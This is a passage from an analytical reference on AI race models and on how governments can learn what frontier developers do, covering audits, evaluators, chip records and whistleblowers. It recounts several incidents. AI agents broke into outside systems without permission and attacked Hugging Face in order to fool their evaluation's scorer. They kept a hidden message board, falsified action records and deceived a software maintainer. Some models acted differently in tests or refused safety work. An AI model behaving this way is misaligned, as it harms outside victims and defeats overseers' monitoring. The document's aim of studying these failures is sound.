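Another assumption of the 2013 model is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead define overall safety as a weighted average, γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. If the winner's safety is 0.9, the loser's is 0.3 and γ is 0.6, overall safety is 0.66, so the risk of disaster is 34%, compared with 10% under the 2013 model.

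Sharing responsibility in this way also leads each state to take fewer precautions, because it gets less of the benefit from them. Countries do too little to cut carbon emissions for a similar reason. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, which has usually taken fewer precautions. In simulations with public knowledge, risk rises steadily as the loser's share grows.

This version fits frontier AI better, because a company in second place can also lose control of a model or have it stolen. So it isn't enough for a government to watch only the leading developer.

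### What history adds

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases from the Cold War and after. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented the rush.

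The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had the opposite effect. The United States learned that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had neglected. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have mostly chosen not to compete. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a different model and reaches the compatible result that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one isn't very capable, the weaker one won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

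These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match its predictions. Even so, the missile race doesn't fit very well. The United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after it had learned that it was ahead, so fear of being behind can't explain that part of the build-up. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully a country built them.

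### When rivals can respond

Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models both treat a race as a single choice. In practice, developers can watch one another for years and respond to what they see, so each can slow down as long as the others do too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research determines how much capability people can handle, and this threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

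The companies can "pace" by both advancing at speed g, which keeps them from going above the threshold. If the danger above it is low, neither company will pace for long, even if each can see everything the other does. If the danger is high enough, pacing is in both companies' interest. In between, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. One thing that can keep them pacing is a threat by each company to race for good if it sees the other break away.

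This threat is weaker when companies keep models internal. Suppose a rival sees a company's models only when the company deploys them, after a lag L. A company that secretly starts to race then gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can react. If g is 0.5 and models stay internal for six months, the lead equals three months of progress at full speed.

A numerical example shows how the lag can end pacing. Let a company's profits be proportional to exp(2A − B), where A is its own capability and B its rival's. Let g be 0.5, the discount rate 3, and the rate of disaster 0.8 whenever capability is above the threshold. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, pacing is then worth 0.40. Breaking away is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once, so neither company does it. If the rival takes one unit of time to notice, breaking away is worth 0.43, and pacing ends. In this example, pacing can last only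 if the lag is no longer than about 0.35 units.

Greater openness makes these companies more cautious, but it makes the bitter rivals in the 2013 model more reckless. The two results are compatible because the second team in a single race can use its knowledge only to overtake the leader, while in a continuing race it can also check whether the leader is keeping a promise. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the speed of monitoring together with trust, defined as a company's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. When trust is high, the chance that two rational companies race forever becomes very small.

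Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an evaluator such as METR track their internal research. The threat works if each company learns promptly whether the other is still pacing, so a regular "yes" or "no" from an evaluator both trust could be enough. That would reveal less about a company's methods and products than full disclosure, though a "no" would still be its rival's cue to start racing.

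### A recipient that is not racing

In all of the races above, what matters is what the racers themselves know. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a neutral third party, but only as someone who estimates the risk without being able to ask the states about their capabilities. Neither they nor Armstrong and colleagues consider what would happen if an outsider learned both sides' capabilities and the racers did not.

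In their models, a team chooses its level of safety based on what it believes about its own capability and its rivals'. If a regulator learns every team's capability and tells nobody, no team's beliefs or behaviour change. Between the bitter rivals, the risk stays at 0.333 instead of rising to 0.417. Telling a regulator therefore avoids the information hazard unless the information leaks or the regulator acts on it.

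Officials' actions can reveal information too. If officials suddenly order company A to delay a release, company B may guess that A has something worth delaying. A rule that applies to every company, and that officials announced before seeing anyone's results, reveals much less.

Competitors must also believe that the regulator will keep quiet. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a game in which a well-meaning adviser makes the person it advises worse off. The adviser would do better to stay silent, but nobody expects it to, because it has a reason to reveal the facts once it has seen them. A regulator that would be tempted to publish alarming results has a similar problem, which a legal duty of confidentiality could reduce.

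Secrecy can keep the regulator's knowledge from doing harm, but the regulator has to act on that knowledge to lower the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes an outsider who can change the price each competitor pays for computing power, though in the paper's main model the competitors know as much as the outsider does. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make a disaster as unlikely as the outsider wishes, because the others can no longer keep up and the favourite can be careful without losing its lead. But a small subsidy to a competitor that is only slightly ahead can make the race more dangerous. An outsider with a poor idea of the competitors' positions could easily subsidise the wrong competitor.

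### A safety floor

A regulator could also set a minimum level of safety for every team. The calculation below is original to this reference. It again uses the bitter rivals of the 2013 model (n = 2, e = 1, μ = 2), with both capabilities public, and adds an enforced safety floor of 0.5.

Without a minimum safety level, the leader can't choose safety above its lead, Δ, because the second team would drop its own precautions and win. When the minimum is 0.5, the second team can't go lower, so the leader can choose 0.5 + Δ, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. If its lead is 0.1, its safety rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

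At μ = 2 the probability density of a lead of size Δ is 1 − Δ/2. The leader falls short of complete safety only when Δ is below 0.5, and then by 0.5 − Δ. The probability of disaster is therefore

∫₀^0.5 (0.5 − Δ)(1 − Δ/2) dΔ ≈ 0.115,

compared with 0.417 without the floor.

Most of this improvement comes from restraining the second team. If the floor did nothing but raise the leader's safety to 0.5 wherever it would have been lower, the risk would fall only to about 0.30. It falls further because the leader no longer has to guard against a rival that takes no precautions.

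The same method gives the risk for other floors. It also works when each team knows only its own capability, although the algebra is longer. With a floor f, a team with capability c stays at the floor if c is below f, and otherwise chooses c/2 + f²/(2c), up to a maximum of 1.

| Safety floor | Risk if capabilities are private | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.417 |
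| 0.25 | 0.304 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.115 |
| 0.75 | 0.109 | 0.030 |

With any of these floors, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. A leader that knows the size of its lead can use all of it for extra safety, while one that doesn't know must give up some of that safety for speed. In this example, public knowledge is dangerous only if nobody limits how far the teams can cut their precautions. If this carries over to real companies, disclosure and regulation would work better together than either alone.

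To enforce the floor, the regulator needs to know how safe each team is, but not how capable. This helps because developers have more commercial reason to hide their capabilities than their precautions. To adjust the floor to the danger, the regulator would also need to know how capable each team is.

The calculation treats safety as a single number that everyone can measure. A real developer's safety depends on its tests, filters, security and much else, and nobody can directly measure the probability of a disaster. A regulator would have to set minimums for things it can observe, such as days of testing, and a company under pressure could meet these while cutting back elsewhere.

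In the model, the race also happens only once, and the minimum safety standard has no downside for society. A real regulator would have to revise its standards as AI systems improved, and required tests can delay useful products. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own. That advice applies here too, and the direction of these results is more credible than the exact numbers.

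The most important assumption is that the regulator can enforce the floor. Suppose the second team secretly ignores it, while the leader trusts that everyone complies. The leader still chooses 0.5 + Δ, and the second team can now win by setting its safety just below the floor. For leads between 0.5 and 1 it has to cut much further, but it can still win. The overall risk is about 0.448, higher than with no floor at all. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that a tiny advantage wins the whole race, but more generally, a company that slows down because it trusts a rule can lose to one that only claims to follow it. A regulator that took both teams' word could leave the public in more danger than if it had made no rule.

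## How a government can learn without relying on a developer's word

A minimum safety standard does little good if a developer can ignore it unnoticed, so a regulator that sets one needs its own evidence of what developers do. It can get that evidence in several ways, which differ in how much they depend on the developer.

| Source of evidence | What it can best establish | What still depends on the developer | Cost to the developer |
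|---|---|---|---|
| Audited reports | Whether a report matches the company's records | Complete records | Fees and staff time |
| Tests through the ordinary interface | What any customer can get a product to do | Releasing the model | Very little |
| Tests with safeguards off, or with access to internals | What the model can do at all | The right version, and enough time | Engineers' time, risk of leaks |
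| Records from computing suppliers | How much training a company could do, and when | Little, if suppliers report directly | Less secrecy about expansion |
| Evaluators inside the company | Plans, incidents and daily practice | An invitation, and candid staff | Office space, staff time, exposure of secrets |
| Protected employee reports | Facts the company has left out | Nothing, if staff feel safe | Possible leaks and disputes |
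| Tests of openly released models | What anyone who downloads the model can do | Publishing the weights | Nothing but bad publicity |

The order is only rough, because evaluators can't work inside a company that won't admit them.

Testing a model can reveal its capabilities, such as whether it can break into a simulated network today. No test will show when its developer plans to start the next training run or how long the developer will spend on safety before release, and questioning the model probably won't either. Evidence of these plans has to come from documents, people, or orders for chips and electricity.

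### Audits and public products

In an audit, the developer writes a report and someone else compares it with the underlying records. If a developer reports 40 days of safety testing, the auditor can check the logs of the computers that ran the tests. This can show that the report is accurate, but not that the tests were good or that the developer logged everything it did.

A company can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that advanced models may do harm before release, through internal misuse, theft or the actions of autonomous systems. Internal auditors can investigate all of these without waiting to be granted access. But the developer pays their salaries, so a government that uses their findings is still relying on the developer.

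Testing a product through its ordinary interface is simpler. Officials open an account, as any customer can, and try to make the product misbehave. In July 2025 CAISI looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the officials found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker. When the officials combined them with an attack on the AI itself, the combination worked about half the time. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the design, but it attacked the released system. The testing did OpenAI little harm and showed the company what to repair.

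A public model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. A company that recognises an official's account could also treat it differently. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Officials can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts under other names.

### Tests with the safeguards off

To measure everything a model can do, testers need the developer to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They may also want to read the reasoning the model writes out as it works, or to study its internal numbers. Such access means more work for the developer's engineers, who have to set it up, and more risk, because a version without filters is dangerous if it leaks. AISI has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with filters switched off, and its results show how much more testers can learn this way.

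AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a test that went wrong. AISI had seven models try to break into simulated networks, and ran the test 122 times. The models had internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

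Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These figures don't reliably show how often Mythos 5 does this, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that agents wrongly believed they couldn't succeed within the rules, although some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed.

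The other five models did not do this in any of their 44 runs, but that is fewer than nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaves in one run in five has a 13% chance of not misbehaving in nine runs. The test therefore gives some reason to worry about Mythos 5, but it is much weaker evidence that the other models behave well.

It is also uncertain how clear the rules were to the agents. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. But AISI acknowledges that it didn't specifically tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

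AISI's next test, run entirely in simulation, addressed part of this problem. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI compared it with two older models, again with the cyber filters off. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

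Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even though its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. That note makes an honest misunderstanding less likely, and testers who saw only the model's actions would have missed it.

OpenAI's system card for Astra gives a different impression, describing Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

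Both findings could be correct. Ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to attack anyone. AISI also counted completed attacks, so a more capable model would score higher even if it tried no more often. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the results would have been about the same as AISI's. Either way, an official who had read only the system card would have expected Astra to cause less of this kind of trouble.

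### What a test can miss

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have behaved differently once it noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real. Models can work out a lot about where they are. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity, despite initial countermeasures.

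Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in them. Testers would see it misbehave only 2% of the time. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks it is playing a game may attack more freely than if it thought someone could get hurt. AISI couldn't tell how far its agents in July believed they were in a fictional scenario, and described the evidence as mixed. A rate measured in a simulation might be too low or too high, and testers don't yet have a good way to tell which.

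A good result can be hard to interpret for other reasons. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with the work, which left testers with less to judge. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to examine what a model did as well as its score.

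Another problem is that tests become too easy as models improve. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By the start of December, two models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

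The success rate went from 0% to 100% with no intermediate result, and it can't rise any further for the next model. Time and cost can still show differences between models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI could keep using the same network for a while to measure speed and cost, but it would learn nothing about harder targets.

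AISI treats its results as a lower limit on what the models can do, but Zero Energy was in some ways easier than a real company network. Nobody was defending it, some standard Windows protections were off, and a set-up error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless used the result to warn organisations to improve their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as adding that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The warning seems a sensible use of imperfect evidence. Most of the advice was worth following anyway, so the NCSC needed less certainty than a regulator would need to delay a release.

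Short access makes these problems worse. Twelve 42.6-hour runs would take three weeks if done one after another. Testers with enough hardware can do them at the same time, but they can't build another Zero Energy in the two weeks before a release. AISI has also found that a small computing budget tends to make a model look weaker than it is.

Finally, testers usually depend on the developer to give them the right model. When they connect to it over the internet, they can't see which weights are producing the answers. A developer might supply an old version by mistake, or carry on training after the test. To reduce this risk, the developer could give officials a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if the weights did. Someone would then have to check that the released model has the same fingerprint. The testers could also repeat a sample of their tests after release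 and look for differences.

### Chips and electricity

A developer can hide a model more easily than the hardware needed to train it. Chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers keep records of large orders, and a government could require them to report those orders directly. Because companies order chips and power well before they use them, these records also give some advance notice of a developer's plans.

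An official can use a developer's chip order to estimate the most training the developer could do. A modern AI chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If a developer runs 100,000 of them at 40% of that speed, it can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it would need more than nine months. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the larger cluster would draw roughly 140 megawatts, so the official can compare the chip order with the electricity contract.

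This evidence is better at ruling things out than at showing what happened. If a company has had access to only 10,000 chips for three months, it can't have completed the larger run. But a company with 100,000 chips might have trained one large model, trained many small ones, or only served its customers. The records also don't show how efficiently it trains.

Suppliers of chips and computing power aren't always independent of developers. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it. A government should therefore get records from more than one supplier, and check electricity use as well as chips. The burden on developers is modest, but their competitors would want to see the records, so the government would have to keep them secure.

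### Evaluators inside the company

Hardware records can show that a developer is preparing something large, but finding out what it is usually requires reading the company's documents and talking to its staff. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei called in June 2026 for qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous ones. His September essay went further on access by committing Anthropic to bring outside evaluators into the company without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

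Anthropic began to carry this out within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

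METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the request was justified.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has top-level access so far. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, but to match Anthropic in substance, it would have to let evaluators in and give up control over what they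 publish. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluation.

Outsiders working inside the company can learn things that no test could show, such as whether managers have shortened a testing schedule, whether staff are ignoring a monitor's warnings, or whether a stronger model is already in use. They can also confirm that a government has tested the right version. However, the company has to expose its trade secrets to them, and its employees may become more guarded in what they write down.

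Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks METR's six people are far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he objects to Anthropic's comparison of them to bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. He says examiners have whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR's six have to keep up with a large volume of internal documents as they design their own tests.

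A small team that can read only some of a developer's records can still find out a good deal about the developer's habits, but it could easily miss one bad decision. If METR can examine a random 5% of Anthropic's safety records, and a problem appears in 20 of the full set, it has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of those 20. If the problem appears in a single memo, the chance is 5%. The team would do better to choose some records at random and some for their importance than to read whatever the developer suggests.

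METR also differs from bank examiners in that it is there by Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw. METR knows this when it decides how bluntly to write. An abrupt end to the arrangement would look bad for Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but bank examiners don't have to worry about being sent away.

### What a government gets from private evaluators

METR's published findings about Anthropic give officials independent knowledge, but no more than other readers get. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the government the passages that METR removes. To give the government insight beyond what the public gets, METR would need permission to report to officials directly, with fewer redactions, and to warn them before it publishes.

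If an evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, the published reviews may be a favourable selection. A government that sees only those reviews can't tell whether a missing one was damning or never took place. The evaluator could address this simply by telling officials when it starts each review, so that they can ask about any that never appear.

Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This independence is hard to guarantee when there are few developers and evaluators need all of them to cooperate. A government could help by paying for evaluations directly or through a fund that every developer must contribute to.

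Officials also need a way to check the evaluators. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges in a test of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI used different tests and also found a large gap between the two models in Zero Energy. Such agreement gives a government better reason to trust the private tester on matters the government hasn't tested itself.

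A government still has to run some tests itself because, as AISI argued in 2024, state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information.

### Reports from employees

Every method described so far can fail if a company hides the relevant facts from the people looking for them, but its employees may still know those facts. An employee who learns that the company has cut its tests short or misreported an incident could tell a designated official in confidence, with legal protection against dismissal. The official would then request documents or tell evaluators where to look.

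Whistleblower protection has to cover contracts as well as jobs. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped these terms after they became public. Some regulators also offer rewards. In securities fraud cases with penalties of more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects.

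Employees are among the best sources on a developer's plans because they often hear about a new training run or an earlier release date long before outsiders do. But an employee may see only part of a decision, misunderstand it or hold a grudge, and a plan known only to a few executives may never reach an official. Officials should usually treat a single report as a reason to start an inquiry rather than as proof. The report is much stronger evidence if the employee can point to a document or if someone on another team independently describes the same thing.

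Protecting employees who disclose information can harm honest developers. Employees might disclose trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and managers who fear this may tell their staff less. A rule that protects employees who report to a secure government office, but not those who publish secrets, would limit the harm.

### Models anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can test the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, without asking permission. It can be sure it has the right version, and the developer can't watch the tests. This is especially useful for testing models from Chinese developers, which have little reason to give American or British officials access.

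AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also gave the models a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

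The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the simulated attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading model for cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI gives this attack less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated both models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

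The estimate means defenders may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with abilities like those of today's best public models. But AISI counted from models' public release dates. If an American company had used its model internally for three months before releasing it, the Chinese models were up to ten months behind the best that existed. AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026.

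A government assessment can be hasty and still be useful. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and they based their overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In the same 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

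If the officials had waited for the weights, they could have tested Kimi K3 more thoroughly, but attackers would have had them by then too. No test of the model could show what Moonshot was training next. To learn that, foreign officials would have to rely mainly on intelligence agencies and on what they know about China's supply of chips.

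## Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems without permission. The companies hadn't intended this, and OpenAI, at least, found out late. Comparing when different people learned of these break-ins provides a rough test of whether safety requires more disclosure or requires governments to have their own information.

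| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to a government | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown | Break-in, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | August, by the 12th | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
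| Google's breach | May | Unknown | Unknown | September |

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives no date for any notice to a government. Anthropic announced its three breaches itself and said they happened during misconfigured evaluations. Google confirmed its breach only after a press report.

### Two kinds of delay

Each delay consists of the time the developer takes to discover what its agents have done and the time it then takes to tell the people who need to know.

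| Incident | Days before the developer knew | Days it knew before giving notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 to the victim, 1 to the public | 9 to the victim, 10 to the public |
| Medicare portal | 43–54 | 29–40 | 83 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 |
| Google's breach | Unknown | Unknown | At least 93 |

The totals for Anthropic and Google are counted to the public announcement, because the dates of any earlier private notice are unknown. The Medicare figures are ranges because The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports only that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while government documents show that OpenAI's security team had written it up by 12 August. The figure of 84 days comes from comparing the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the notice, and using Australian time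 for both gives 83.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, and Australia had required it to report within three days of discovery, the government would have heard 57 days after the break-in instead of 83. If there had been no such rule but OpenAI's monitoring had caught the agent within a day, the delay would have been 30 days, even if the company had still waited 29 days to tell anyone. With both the rule and the monitoring, the delay would have been four days.

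In this example, no reporting deadline could have brought the total below 54 days, because a duty to report shortens only the time after a developer discovers an incident. Monitoring helps the developer discover it sooner. A regulator that enforces a deadline also needs to check the discovery date, since the developer normally supplies it.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before it understood what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Its technical report of 26 August lists several signals the company missed. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where supposedly isolated agents left notes for one another. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that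 it did not need to be stopped.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face four days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board in early July, or didn't see why it mattered.

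Staff can know something is wrong before an incident is discovered. The tool worked on 27 June, but the people who read its alert let the evaluation continue. A better tool would have made little difference that day, but a rule requiring staff to stop an evaluation when agents break out of their limits might have prevented the attack.

A duty to report near misses might also have helped, because a report about one incident can speed up the discovery of the next. If OpenAI had been required to report the 5 July compromise within three days, officials would have heard by 8 July, three days before the attack. But they would have needed the power to stop the evaluations, and it is hard to be confident that they would have recognised a danger that OpenAI's own incident leaders had missed and acted on it within three days.

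Once the attack began, reports to a government would have been too slow. The agents went from their first foothold on one machine to administrative access across several parts of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

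OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, in which automated systems examine agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, monitoring could have prevented the whole attack. However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and the only support for the claim is OpenAI's own statement. The next attack may look quite different and will be harder to catch.

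Hugging Face announced the break-in within three days after it ended, but the announcement did little to help OpenAI identify its agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer asking about its own data. It began to investigate its agents only on 19 July, after an alert about activity inside its systems.

The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two of them and said the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. If the companies had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner. OpenAI might then have stopped the agents before they got deeper into its systems on 19 July. This depends on when Hugging Face found the server name, which OpenAI doesn't say.

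General warnings were already public. In May, METR had published a report documenting dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anyone at OpenAI could have read the report, but a company can't learn from a list of past incidents that one is happening on its own servers. Exchanging evidence directly between the two companies would probably have been more useful than further publication.

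### What METR and Redwood Research could establish

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

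The investigators studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI gives neither number in its own technical report. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the company didn't intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

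The investigators also gave a different account of the agents' motives. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the evaluation's tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers themselves. The agents held back because they wrongly believed the automated scorer would check how they had got the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

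This difference affects what a developer should fix. If agents are only trying to get the answers, the developer can hide the answers better. If they are trying to deceive whatever is judging them, hiding the answers won't be enough, and the developer also has reason to doubt its other evaluations.

The two reports also seem to differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of actions, which agents had deliberately created in small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders or monitors read. The two statements may refer to different logs. If a monitor does read false records, it may miss the next attack.

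The outside investigators could also test whether OpenAI had given them enough material, which readers of OpenAI's report cannot do. The company first supplied about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a larger set of 1,196, some of which they already had. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

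The investigation covered only the seven questions that the investigators and OpenAI had agreed on. These left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators briefly discuss events from 26 June onward, but almost everything they read dates from 7 July or later.

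OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

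The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and couldn't rule out that the agents had also lied.

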